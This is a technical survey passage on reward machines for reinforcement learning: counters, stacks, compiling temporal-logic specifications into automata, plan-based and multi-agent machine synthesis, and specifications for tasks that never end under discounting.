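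The designer also has to decide what happens if the agent takes more than N items. If the machine stays in u_N, the agent can take N + 5 items, return N of them and collect the reward with five still in its bag. Ending the episode without a reward is safer.

Tracking nested events takes much more memory than counting, because their order matters as well as their number. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the agent finds a treasure in a maze and must then undo its moves in reverse order. With four directions there are 4ⁿ possible paths of n moves, and each has a different correct way back. A machine that handles every path of up to ten moves needs about 1.4 million states, whereas counting to ten needs 11.

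In practice, most training episodes have a step limit. An agent with 500 steps can't take more than 500 items, so a finite machine exists in principle, but it may be too large. The environment may also store the information that the machine would otherwise have to track. If a detector can tell whether the agent's bag is empty, a single non-terminal state that gives the reward when "exit ∧ empty" holds can replace all N + 1.

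### Counters

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds a fixed number of counters to the machine. Each transition can depend on whether a counter is zero and can add a fixed integer to it. One of the paper's tasks is to visit the letter A several times, then B, then C as often as A. The automaton for this task needs two non-terminal states and one counter, which goes up at each A and down at each C. It gives a reward of 1 when the counter returns to zero. With two counters, an automaton of this kind can simulate any computer program.

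The counter values become part of the product MDP. On a grid of 100 cells with a limit of 100 steps, two machine states and one counter give 100 × 2 × 101 = 20,200 combinations. Three machine states and two counters give about 3 million. An ordinary reward machine with one state per count would give a product MDP of similar size. Counters shorten the task's description, but the agent still has to learn what to do at each count.

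Bester and colleagues speed this up by reusing each real step. Their algorithm computes the reward that the step would have earned under every combination of machine state and counter values, and learns from all of them. It converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each state.

They tested the idea in an office gridworld where the agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee per item and delivers everything. A wrong number of coffees ends the episode in failure. The counting machine handles any amount of mail with three non-terminal states and two counters. The equivalent reward machine needed a state for each combination of stage and counter values, and they had to write a program to generate it. The agent also learned faster with the counting machine.

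It also learned faster on a letter task, but that comparison was less fair. The researchers trained a separate reward machine for each number of letters, although one machine with an upper bound could have covered every number they tested.

### Stacks

A pushdown reward machine has a stack, a list that it can read and change only at the top. In the maze, it adds each move to the stack on the way in. On the way out, the top symbol shows which move to undo next. These machines can express deterministic context-free tasks, such as matching brackets and retracing a path. They are more powerful than automata with one counter and less powerful than automata with two.

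A policy that sees the whole stack may have to deal with exponentially many stack contents. Using counters instead doesn't avoid this. Varricchione and colleagues show that when an agent must reproduce a sequence made up of two symbols in reverse, any counting automaton for the task needs exponentially many combinations of counter values. They address the problem by showing the policy only the top k symbols of the stack. With four directions and k = 1, the policy has only five possible views of the stack, one for each direction and one for an empty stack.

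In the maze, seeing only the top symbol of the stack is enough, because that symbol determines the next move. In another test, the stack held one to five paint stains and the agent had to order the right amount of soap. Only the agent that could see all five symbols always ordered the right amount.

To check whether k symbols are enough, Varricchione and colleagues propose solving the task with the full stack, up to some maximum length, and then testing whether situations with the same top k symbols have the same value and the same best actions. This requires solving the large problem first, and the check is stricter than necessary. In the maze, discounting makes a long way back worth less than a short one, so the values differ even though the best move is the same.

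Agents that saw only the top symbol learned to solve 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 mazes. Agents that saw the full stack, or used a counting automaton with ordinary Q-learning, solved only the smallest. The counting agent that reused its experience never succeeded. The counting agents struggled partly because of computing time. Their automaton stored the path as one large number and had to build up each addition in small steps, and episodes had a time limit. On a version of the letter task, which suits counters, the top-symbol agent did about as well as the best counting agent.

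The stack also helped in a continuous environment, where the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then respond, in reverse order, to whether each number was odd or even. On the larger of two maps, the agent with the machine learned the task, while an agent with a recurrent network did not improve.

### Stored values and richer conditions

*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language designed for checking the events in a running system. A specification in this language can store a value and use it later. After each event, a monitor rewrites the specification into what remains to be done, and this remainder is the machine state. For "N times A, then N times B", the remainder after two As allows either another A or exactly two Bs.

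Stored values can grow without limit, so there may be infinitely many remainders. If so, algorithms that keep a table of states are no longer guaranteed to converge. The exact expressive power of these machines is an open question.

In the main experiment, the agent read a number N from 1 to 10 and later had to visit the letter D that many times. The new method learned the task for every N, while counting automata failed above 3. But the researchers had defined the automata's events only up to 3, so the result doesn't show that counters are too weak. It does show that the language is convenient for events that carry numbers. For N up to 3, the counting agent that reused its experience learned faster.

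Donnelly and colleagues also argue that counting automata must grow with M if the task depends on whether A occurred at least M times, because counters can only test for zero. This seems too pessimistic, since an automaton could set one counter to M at the start, subtract 1 at each A until the counter reaches zero, and then test for zero.

Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines test the raw observation directly (for example, "5 ≤ x < 6"), but they have no memory beyond their finitely many states. First-order reward machines also allow richer conditions without adding memory. If the observation includes the number of items held, a symbolic machine can compare that number with a threshold. Otherwise it has the same counting limit as any other finite machine. When Krug and Neider supplied the correct machine, agents performed exactly as they did with an ordinary reward machine and a hand-written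 labelling function. The agents reached the best possible score in a discrete gridworld and good but not optimal scores in continuous environments.

### Objectives that more memory cannot express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a single Markovian reward can rank all policies in the same order as a given objective. Such a reward can always make one chosen deterministic policy optimal, but learning algorithms rarely find the optimum in complex environments, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. For three kinds of objective, a Markovian reward usually cannot do this, and a reward machine helps with only some of them.

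**Several objectives.** If an objective combines the expected returns of several reward functions, a single Markovian reward can express it only if a weighted sum of those functions can. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out maximising the worst of several returns, or maximising one return while keeping another above a threshold. The result also applies to reward machines, because the product MDP is itself an MDP. If a machine could rank every policy correctly, a weighted sum could do so without the machine.

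Suppose, for example, that an agent makes one delivery, to office A or office B, and the objective is to maximise the smaller of the two offices' expected numbers of deliveries. Always choosing A scores 0, as does always choosing B, but tossing a coin scores 0.5. Under any reward machine, even one with counters or a stack, the expected reward for the coin toss is the average of the expected rewards for A and B. The objective requires those two to be equal, so the expected reward cannot be higher for the coin toss.

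A machine can help if the designer instead wants fairness within each run. It can record which office is behind over many deliveries and reward the agent for serving that office next.

A risk-averse designer may prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Designers usually express this preference by maximising the expected value of a concave function of the return, such as its square root. Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least 0.5, two Markovian rewards that rank all possible trajectories alike have returns that differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. So no Markovian reward can turn the return into its square root in every environment.

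A reward machine can express the square root of an episode's total reward if episodes have a fixed maximum length and there are finitely many possible rewards. Without discounting, the machine state records the total so far, w, and a gain of x earns √(w + x) − √w. These rewards add up to the square root of the final total. For example, a gain of 5 earns 2.24 when the total so far is 0 and 0.68 when it is 11. With discounting, the machine must also record the time step. The number of states can be very large, and without a limit on episode length, no finite machine is exact. Reward machines still cannot express objectives that depend on the spread of returns across runs, such as their variance, for the same reason as in the coin toss.

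The task "always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, not what it does. Skalse and Abate show that an ordinary reward can express such a task in any one environment, but no single reward works in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. Reward machines have the same problem. If an agent walks through a door and never tries to go back, the label trace is the same whether or not the door has locked. A proposition such as "start reachable" would solve this, but detecting whether it is true would require knowing how the environment works.

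No alternative can express every task either. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify an objective. Reward machines can express some tasks that linear temporal logic and long-run average reward cannot, but each of those can express tasks that reward machines cannot, including some about runs that never end. The researchers suspect that the most expressive options are too hard to optimise in general.

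### Choosing a formalism

A designer can decide in four steps.

1. Check that the objective is the average of a score that each run earns on its own. If it combines several averages or depends on what could have happened, choose an algorithm designed for that kind of objective.
2. Look for a proposition that already holds the necessary memory, such as "bag empty".
3. Work out which histories the machine must tell apart, using the episode limit as a bound if the task has none. The table gives the number of non-terminal states for some common cases.
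4. Multiply that number by the number of environment states to estimate the size of the product.

| What the machine must remember | States | For n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress through n events in a fixed order | n | 10 |
| Items outstanding, up to n | n + 1 | 11 |
| Which of n events have occurred, in any order, until all have | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1,023 |
| A path of up to n moves in four directions | at least (4ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/3 | 1,398,101 |

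A short program can generate a machine with a few dozen states, so a richer formalism probably isn't worth using at that size. Counters are worth considering when the bound is large or likely to change, though they won't shrink the product. A stack is better when the agent must deal with the latest item first and can act on the top few symbols alone, because the policy then stays small however long the history gets. The Runtime Monitoring Language suits events that carry numbers, and symbolic machines suit environments where writing the labelling function is the main obstacle.

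## Compiling a machine from a formal specification

Building a reward machine by hand means writing a complete set of edge conditions for every state, and even an ordinary task like "collect four materials in any order, then use the factory" needs 17 states. A designer can instead describe success in a formal language and have a program generate the states and edges. The description can be a formula about the label trace, or a symbolic model of the environment together with a goal.

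### Temporal logic and its relatives

A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions with "and", "or", "not" and a few operators that refer to other steps of the trace.

| Operator | Name | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| Xφ | next | there is a next step and φ is true there |
| WXφ | weak next | φ is true at the next step, or there is no next step |
| ◇φ | eventually | φ is true now or at some later step |
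| □φ | always | φ is true now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that |
| φ R ψ | release | ψ is true up to and including the first step where φ is true, or throughout if φ never is |

McIlraith gives the household rule "do not vacuum while someone is sleeping", which becomes □¬(vacuum ∧ sleeping). The rule "at night, stay in the shed" becomes □(night → shelter). Some authors write F for ◇ and G for □.

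LTL describes infinite traces, and LTLf uses the same operators for finite ones. At the last step of a finite trace, Xφ is false for every φ, so the formula ¬X true holds only at that step and can be abbreviated as "last". Some formulas also mean something different in LTLf. For example, □◇coffee requires coffee infinitely often on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it only requires coffee at the last step, because ◇coffee must hold there too and there are no later steps. Training episodes end, so LTLf is usually the natural choice. Alechina and Logan add that LTLf makes it easy to combine goals with rules that must hold throughout.

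Two fragments of ordinary LTL, co-safe and safe formulas, also compile into a DFA. Every trace that satisfies a co-safe formula has a good prefix, a finite beginning that guarantees satisfaction however the trace continues. Every trace that violates a safe formula has a bad prefix, which likewise guarantees violation. The designer can reward the good prefix or penalise the bad one. Formulas such as □◇coffee belong to neither fragment and need automata that read infinite traces.

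Past-time LTL describes what has already happened, using operators such as "yesterday", "since" and "sometime in the past". Rewards also depend on what has happened so far, which is why Bacchus and colleagues chose past-time LTL to specify them in 1996. Regular expressions describe traces by concatenation, choice and repetition. They can express every task that a DFA can recognise, whereas LTLf cannot. For example, "reward every second delivery" needs a machine with two states and a short regular expression, but no LTLf formula can distinguish an even number of deliveries from an odd one. Linear dynamic logic (LDLf) can also express every task that a DFA can recognise, but Camacho and colleagues consider its syntax less intuitive.

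### One target for many languages

No single language suits every task, and a learning algorithm written for one language doesn't work with the others. The Toronto group, for example, had written one algorithm that accepted only a fragment of LTL and another that accepted only reward machines. Camacho and colleagues proposed compiling all these languages into reward machines. A new language then needs only a translator, a new learning algorithm works with every language, and a designer can combine rewards written in different languages.

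The compiler takes a list of rewarded formulas, {(r₁ : φ₁), …, (rₙ : φₙ)}. After each step, the agent should receive the sum of the rᵢ whose formulas are true of the whole run so far.

### From a formula to an automaton

Compilation starts by separating what a formula requires now from what it requires later:

◇φ = φ ∨ X◇φ

□φ = φ ∧ WX□φ

φ U ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ))

The current label determines the truth of every part of the formula outside X and WX. This leaves a set of formulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy, and each such set becomes a state. The result is a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA), which may have several possible next states for one label and accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state.

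The formula ◇(wood ∧ ◇factory) means "collect wood, and use the factory at the same time or later". Its NFA has three states, distinguished by what remains to be satisfied: the whole formula in A, only ◇factory in B, and nothing in C. If the label is {wood}, the NFA can move from A to B, using this piece of wood to meet the wood requirement, or stay in A, leaving the requirement to be met by a later piece.

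A reward machine must be deterministic, so the next step is to convert the NFA into a deterministic automaton (DFA). Each DFA state is the set of all NFA states that are possible after the labels read so far, and it is accepting if the set contains an accepting NFA state. Here the DFA starts in {A}, moves to {A, B} when the agent collects wood, and then moves to {A, B, C} when the agent uses the factory. The other five subsets are unreachable, so the DFA has three states.

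The last step, minimisation, merges any two states that accept exactly the same continuations. This three-state DFA is already minimal.

### Wood and iron in any order

Camacho and colleagues use a task from a simplified version of the game Minecraft: to build a bridge, the agent has to gather wood and iron, in either order, and then use the factory. They write it as

◇(wood ∧ ◇factory) ∧ ◇(iron ∧ ◇factory)

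Each half has the three-state DFA just described. Running the two side by side gives 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of states, all reachable, which minimisation reduces to five states. If the agent has collected wood but no iron, whether it has used the factory since then makes no difference, because it still needs iron and then the factory, and that later use of the factory satisfies both halves. The same holds with wood and iron exchanged. The three pairs in which the agent has both materials and only needs to use the factory also merge into one.

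| Machine state | Outstanding formula | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| u₀, neither material | the whole formula | wood ∧ iron ∧ factory → done; wood ∧ iron ∧ ¬factory → u₃; wood ∧ ¬iron → u₁; iron ∧ ¬wood → u₂; otherwise stay |
| u₁, wood | ◇(iron ∧ ◇factory) | iron ∧ factory → done; iron ∧ ¬factory → u₃; otherwise stay |
| u₂, iron | ◇(wood ∧ ◇factory) | wood ∧ factory → done; wood ∧ ¬factory → u₃; otherwise stay |
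| u₃, both | ◇factory | factory → done; otherwise stay |
| done | none | stay |

No smaller automaton can represent this task, because no two of the states u₀ to u₃ can be merged. The label {iron, factory} completes the task from u₁ but not from u₀ or u₂, {wood, factory} completes it from u₂ but not from u₀, and {factory} alone completes it only from u₃.

In the English task, the factory comes after the materials. The edges show that the formula also accepts a use of the factory in the same step as the last material, because ◇factory includes the present step. From u₀, the single label {wood, iron, factory} satisfies the formula. This makes no difference on a map where the three things are in separate cells, but if one cell contains both iron and a factory, an agent that already has wood earns the reward on entering it. To require the factory at a later step, the designer can write X◇factory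 in both halves of the formula. The minimal automaton still has five states, but collecting the last material now always leads to u₃. X factory without the ◇ would be too strict, because it requires the factory at the very next step.

### Attaching and combining rewards

Suppose formula φₖ has a DFA with states Uₖ, transition function δₖ and accepting states Accₖ. Camacho and colleagues build one machine for the whole list by running the DFAs in parallel:

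U = U₁ × … × Uₙ

δᵤ((u₁, …, uₙ), σ) = (δ₁(u₁, σ), …, δₙ(uₙ, σ))

δᵣ((u₁, …, uₙ), σ) = the sum of rₖ over every k with δₖ(uₖ, σ) in Accₖ

They prove that this machine gives exactly the rewards that the list specifies.

Because of the third line, the machine for a task like building the bridge gives a reward of 1 when the bridge is built and again at every later step, since every longer run also satisfies the formula. Alechina and Logan avoid this by making the accepting state terminal, which ends the episode after a single reward. Camacho and colleagues change the formula instead. Their version of the coffee task adds a clause that allows an agent with coffee to be at the office only at the last step, so the formula is true on delivery and false at every later step.

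The same problem affects attempts to reward partial progress. A formula specifies when a task is complete, but the designer must decide separately how much to reward partial completion. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for building the bridge, which ends the episode, and adds (0.2 : ◇wood) to encourage collecting wood. The addition gives 0.2 at every step from the first piece of wood onwards. With γ = 0.9, finishing the bridge then earns 1 but forfeits discounted future rewards totalling 1.8, so the best policy is to pick up wood and never build the bridge.

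The designer can fix this with the formula (¬wood) U (wood ∧ last), which is true only when the agent has just collected its first wood. Its DFA has three states, so the product has up to 5 × 3 = 15 states. But the bridge machine already records whether the agent has wood, so merging states with the same future rewards brings the total back to five, with the 0.2 on the edges where the agent first collects wood.

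### How large the machine can get

In the worst case, the construction produces exponential growth at two steps. A formula with n subformulas can leave up to 2ⁿ different sets of subformulas still to be satisfied, so the NFA can have 2ⁿ states. The deterministic automaton can have one state for each subset of those states, or 2^(2ⁿ) in total, which is about 4.3 billion for n = 5. Alechina and Logan point out that the product MDP inherits this growth.

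The minimal automaton is often much smaller than the bound. Only three subformulas of the bridge formula, its two halves and ◇factory, can carry over from one step to the next. The bound is therefore 2^(2³) = 256 states, but the minimal automaton has five.

Camacho and colleagues report that translation tools such as Spot work well in practice, but give no measurements. Alechina and Logan list several more tools, including LTLf2DFA, Lydia and Owl. LTLf2DFA relies on Mona, an older automata program that minimises intermediate results so that redundant states do not accumulate.

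However, no tool can remove states that the task requires. If the agent must collect n materials in any order before reaching the factory, the formula grows by one clause per material, but the minimal automaton has 2ⁿ + 1 states, one for each set of materials collected and one for completion. Ten materials give 1,025 states, and on a map of 41 × 41 cells the product MDP has about 1.7 million non-terminal states.

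A small change in a specification's wording can affect the machine's size as much as the choice of tool. For example, a machine might reward a delivery that somebody requested earlier. If the request must have come within the last ten steps, the machine only has to track the time since the latest request, which takes 11 states. If it must have come exactly ten steps ago, the machine has to track which of the last ten steps had a request, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

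In the worst case, past-time formulas need only exponentially many states, although Camacho and colleagues quote a double-exponential bound for them too. A deterministic automaton needs to store just which subformulas were true one step ago, as in the method of Bacchus and colleagues. With n subformulas, that takes about 2ⁿ states.

Taking the product of DFAs also increases the number of states. If the DFAs have m₁, …, mₙ states, the combined machine has at most m₁ × … × mₙ. Five unrelated tasks with five states each can need 3,125 states. The combined machine is smaller than this bound, as in the wood example, only when the formulas track the same events.

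Writing the formulas also takes training. The extra clause in the coffee formula is there only because of how the compiler assigns rewards, and a newcomer would be unlikely to think of it. People also misread formulas they did not write.

### Planning models as specifications

The bridge formula doesn't describe how bridges work. An agent that collects wood, visits the factory, collects iron and visits the factory again satisfies it, even if the first visit used up the wood. The formula also rules out any other way to build a bridge. A designer could write just ◇bridge, but that compiles into a two-state machine with no intermediate stages to help the agent learn.

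A planning model supplies the missing knowledge separately from the goal. It consists of propositions and high-level actions, each with preconditions and effects. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, use this one:

| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| get wood, get iron or get grass | – | has that material | – |
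| use factory | has wood, has iron | has bridge | has wood, has iron |
| use toolshed | has wood, has grass | has bridge | has wood, has grass |

The goal is "has bridge". A standard planning program finds a sequence of actions that reaches it, and the agent learns by trial and error which movements carry out each action. For another task in the same environment, the user only has to name another goal.

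*Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2019) describes how to turn a plan into a reward machine. A sequential plan fixes the order of all the actions, so its machine is a chain. The machine advances one state whenever the label matches the next action, and it gives a reward of 1 at the end. A partial-order plan fixes only the necessary order, such as wood and iron before the factory. Its machine has one state for each set of completed actions, and the program creates these states only as it needs them.

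For the iron bridge, the plan-based machine has the same five states as the one compiled from the formula, but it treats simultaneous events differently. The label must match the action exactly, so {iron, factory} matches neither "get iron" nor "use factory", and the machine stays in the same state. In the workshop cell with both iron and a factory, the formula's machine would give credit too easily, while the plan-based machine would never register the iron.

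### Why one plan can be a bad specification

A machine built from a plan rewards the agent only for carrying out that plan, so an agent that reaches the goal another way gets no reward, even if the other way is shorter. If a sequential plan starts with wood, an agent standing beside the iron has to fetch the wood and come back. A partial-order plan removes that problem but still commits the agent to one kind of bridge.

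*Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020) proved the corresponding ranking. The agent has a set of learned skills, one for each kind of high-level action, and a controller that chooses among them. If the planning model describes the skills' effects correctly, the best policy without a plan is at least as good as the best one under a partial-order plan, which is at least as good as the best one under a sequential plan.

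The ranking compares the best possible policies, and restrictions can still help during training. On the last of four tasks in the office gridworld, the agent with a partial-order plan needed 70,000 training steps to find a route within about 10 steps of the optimal length. An agent with the same skills but no plan took at least 1.8 million training steps to do as well, though it eventually came within 5 steps of the optimal length. Ordinary Q-learning took 3.85 million training steps and found the optimum. The first two agents had a head start because they had practised their skills on the earlier tasks.

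Results were worse in the Minecraft-like environment, where the planning model was not quite accurate. An agent carrying wood there automatically turns it into a plank when it crosses a tool bench, even if it still needs the wood. The sequential plan gave reasonable results after little training, but the partial-order plan did no better than using no plan. Checking after each skill which part of the plan was still valid improved the partial-order results significantly, but the policies were still poor.

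The choice of reward values also affects whether the optimal policy reaches the goal. Illanes and colleagues assume that some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state. They show that the optimal policy then always reaches it if every step has a negative reward and γ = 1, or if the only reward is a positive one for reaching the goal and γ is below 1. This guarantee can fail if step rewards are negative and γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of −1 per step for ever has a discounted total of only −10, so waiting for ever gives a higher return than taking a necessary step with a reward of −12.

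They also state that a discounted goal reward minimises the expected number of steps. This is true in deterministic environments but not in general. With γ = 0.9, a route that takes either 1 or 21 steps with equal probability has an expected return of 0.56, compared with 0.39 for a route that always takes 10 steps, even though the first route averages 11 steps.

### Allowing every plan

Varricchione and colleagues remove the restriction by building the machine from all partial-order plans for the goal. Their algorithm works backwards from the goal, which it treats as an unmet condition, and tries every action that could achieve it. It then does the same for each action's preconditions. If one action would undo a condition that another needs, the algorithm tries placing the first action before the condition arises, and also tries placing it after the condition's last use. Whenever a plan is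 complete, the algorithm records it and goes back to the latest untried choice.

The bridge task has two partial-order plans, one for each kind of bridge, which together allow four sequences. The states of a maximally permissive reward machine are the beginnings of these sequences plus a goal state, for a total of nine. "Wood, then iron" and "iron, then wood" are different states, although the agent has the same materials in both. Merging such states would leave seven. The agent receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches the goal, and γ is 1, so the best policy reaches the goal in the fewest steps.

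This machine is permissive only relative to the planning model. Varricchione and colleagues prove that its optimal policies are at least as good as those from any single plan. These policies are optimal for the task itself if the model is adequate for the goal, which roughly means that the quickest way to reach the goal follows one of the plans. If the designer left grass out of the model, no plan would include the rope bridge, so the machine would not include it either.

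The experiments used three tasks: build a bridge, get gold (which requires a bridge), and get either gold or a gem (which requires an axe). There were ten maps of 41 × 41 cells for each task, chosen so that different starting points favoured different plans. Each agent trained for 10 million steps. On all three tasks, the permissive machine led to higher rewards than the partial-order plans taken together, and those did better than the sequential plans. One run of the gold-or-gem task shows the range:

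| Machine built from | Steps to finish |
|---|---|
| All plans | 60 |
| The gem plan | 60 |
| The plan for gold by rope bridge | 63 |
| The plan for gold by iron bridge | not finished after 10 million training steps |

The gem plan alone did as well as the full set, so the advantage of the full set is not having to know beforehand which plan suits the starting point. However, the agents with permissive machines converged more slowly on every task, most noticeably on gold-or-gem, which has the most plans. The number of plans can also grow exponentially with the number of actions. Varricchione and colleagues suggest sampling a varied subset of plans as a compromise, but they have not tested it.

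### Machines for a team

*Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several agents. The abstract model also lists which actions each agent can take and which propositions it can observe. The goal is a formula in alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what a group can bring about. For example, ⟨⟨team⟩⟩(φ U ψ) means that the team has a strategy that reaches ψ and keeps φ true until then. The method accepts only one temporal operator per formula, so it can't express nested requirements such as reaching a goal infinitely often.

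A model checker, a program that tests whether a formula is true of a model, searches for a strategy in which no agent relies on information it cannot observe. The sequence of states this strategy produces becomes the team's reward machine. Each agent then receives its own version, which merges the states that the agent cannot tell apart.

In one task, agent 1 presses a yellow button that lets agent 2 reach a green button. The green button lets agent 3 through, and agents 2 and 3 then press a red button together so that agent 1 can walk to the goal. The team's machine has five states, not counting an error state. Agent 1's own machine has four states because agent 1 cannot observe the green button, and agent 3's machine has three.

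Each agent trains separately with its own machine, so it does not have to learn while its teammates keep changing their behaviour. Varricchione and colleagues prove that if n agents complete their parts with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the team succeeds with probability at least p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1). This lower bound falls quickly as the team grows. If every agent succeeds 99% of the time, the bound is 90% for ten agents and 75% for 25. If every agent succeeds 95% of the time, it is 50% for ten agents and below zero for 25, so it guarantees nothing for the larger team.

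On the button task and on a meeting task with ten agents, the generated machines worked about as well as hand-designed ones. With 25 agents, learning took a similar number of steps, but the model checker needed 23 hours to find the strategy. In a continuous environment where two agents had to catch moving targets in a set order, agents with machines learned both versions of the task, while agents trained together on the same team rewards without a machine never completed either.

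This method also has the single-plan problem, because the model checker supplies only one strategy. In the office gridworld, where the agent must deliver both coffee and mail, the generated machine requires the mail first. The agent learned faster with this machine than with the hand-written one under ordinary Q-learning, probably because the generated machine is smaller. It learned more slowly under an algorithm that reuses each step for every machine state, since the generated machine has fewer states. A machine built from all strategies would be identical to the hand-written one. This extension is easy for a single agent, but a team would also need a way to agree on which strategy to follow.

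## Specifications for tasks that never end

A cleaning robot that must keep returning to its charger has a task that never ends. In LTL the task is □◇charger, or "visit the charger infinitely often". No finite run can show whether the robot has satisfied it, because the robot may still get stuck for good after a thousand visits, or start returning regularly after a million steps without one. The formula has neither good prefixes nor bad ones, so it needs an automaton that reads infinite traces.

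### Büchi automata

A Büchi automaton looks like a finite automaton, but it accepts an infinite trace if some run on that trace passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Two states are enough for □◇charger. The automaton moves to the accepting state q₁ whenever "charger" is true and to q₀ whenever it is false.

This automaton is deterministic, but no deterministic Büchi automaton can express ◇□dock, "eventually enter the dock and stay there forever". If one existed, it would have to reach an accepting state after some finite stay in the dock. The robot could then leave, return until the automaton reached an accepting state again, and repeat this forever. The automaton would visit accepting states infinitely often and so accept this behaviour, even though the robot never stays in the dock permanently.

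A nondeterministic automaton gets around this by guessing when the robot has entered the dock for good. Unrestricted guessing is a problem for a controller because the right guess can depend on future events. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) restricts the guessing. All its accepting states are in a deterministic part, and a run can jump into that part once, without reading a label. Every LTL formula can be translated into an LDBA.

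For ◇□dock, the automaton stays in q₀ whatever labels it reads, until a jump takes it to the accepting state q₁. It remains in q₁ while "dock" is true and moves to a dead end if "dock" becomes false. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) treats the jump as an extra action in the product MDP that changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. The agent fails if it jumps too early or never jumps. With a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state, the LDBA works as a reward machine, except that the agent also chooses when to jump.

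Earlier methods used deterministic Rabin automata, whose acceptance condition also lists transitions that a run may take only finitely often. These methods gave negative rewards for those transitions. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) showed that these rewards can fail to produce an optimal policy, and used limit-deterministic Büchi automata (LDBAs) instead.

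### How discounting changes the task

Suppose the robot earns 1 for each visit to the charger and has two options. Option A reaches the charger at steps 0, 1 and 2, then traps the robot. Option B reaches it at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on for ever. Only B satisfies □◇charger. Their returns are

A: 1 + γ + γ²

B: γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + … = γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰)

With γ = 0.9, A is worth 2.71 and B about 0.54, so the agent prefers A, which violates the specification. With γ = 0.99, A is worth 2.97 and B about 9.5. The agent's preference switches to B at a γ of about 0.971.

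Raising γ doesn't always help. In an example from Jackermeier and Abate, action a always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action b has a 99% chance of leading to a loop that visits one at every step and a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. The returns are 1/(1 − γ²) for a and 0.99/(1 − γ) for b, so b has the higher return for every γ above about 0.01, even though a is more likely to satisfy the specification. With γ = 0.99, the returns are about 50 for a and 99 for b.

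Long-run average reward has the same problem. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that always accepts once every ten steps with one that has a 50% chance of accepting at every step and a 50% chance of never accepting. The first policy is better under the specification, but its average reward is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the second.

### Discounting only when the automaton accepts

These examples go wrong because the return depends on how often the automaton accepts. Hahn and colleagues remove the effect of timing by adding a success state to the product MDP. Each time the automaton accepts, the run moves to the success state with probability 1 − λ, and the agent maximises the probability of reaching it. A run with n accepting visits succeeds with probability 1 − λⁿ, and a run with infinitely many succeeds with probability 1. With λ = 0.9, the probability of success is 0.27 for option A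 and 1 for option B.

The drawback is that rewards arrive very late. With λ = 0.99, success takes 100 accepting visits on average, or 1,000 steps under option B. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with more frequent rewards and a biased discount. Eventual discounting, which Jackermeier and Abate take from Voloshin and colleagues, is similar. The agent earns a reward at every accepting visit, and the discount depends on how many such visits there have been, not how many steps. With γ = 0.9, option A is worth 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 2.44 and option B 9.

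Both methods still need a parameter close enough to 1, and how close depends on the environment. Suppose option C visits the charger regularly, but each visit has a 0.2% chance of trapping the robot afterwards. The robot will eventually get stuck, so C satisfies the specification with probability 0. Option D has a 20% chance of trapping the robot before its first visit and is safe otherwise. With λ = 0.99, C scores 0.83 and D scores 0.80, so the agent chooses C. With λ = 0.999, C scores 0.33, so the agent chooses D. A designer can't tell which λ is high enough without knowing how rare traps can be.

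The known guarantee for eventual discounting also depends on how many accepting visits occur in failing runs. The learned policy's probability of satisfying the specification is at most 2 · ln(1/γ) · O below the best possible, where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes in runs that fail. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.06 if O is 3. Under option C, failing runs make 500 visits on average, so the bound is about 10, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

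Eventual discounting also doesn't reward speed, because a policy that takes 10,000 steps to reach a goal earns as much as one that takes ten. Jackermeier and Abate therefore used ordinary discounting in their system, accepting a slightly lower probability of success so that the agent would finish sooner.

### Which specifications can become rewards

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked whether a specification can be translated into a reward without such parameters. The translation may use the environment's states, actions and labels, but not its transition probabilities. For any transition probabilities, every policy that maximises the reward must also maximise the probability of satisfying the specification.

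With discounted rewards, this is impossible even for "eventually reach the office". Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 on arrival and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One door leads straight to the office with probability 0.99 and to a dead end otherwise. Another leads to a waiting room, where the robot has a 0.001 probability of getting through to the office at each step. The robot is certain to reach the office eventually through the waiting room, but that route is worth only about 0.009, against 0.99 for the direct door.

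Different rewards or more machine states can't fix this. If the waiting room never let the agent through, the machine would have to reward the direct door more. If it let the agent through very rarely, the early steps would hardly change, and they contribute nearly all of the discounted reward, so the machine would still reward the direct door more. The same argument applies to machines with infinitely many states, and a similar one applies to safety specifications such as "never enter the cellar". The coffee machine also makes the agent trade the probability of a delivery against its speed, which may be what the designer wants.

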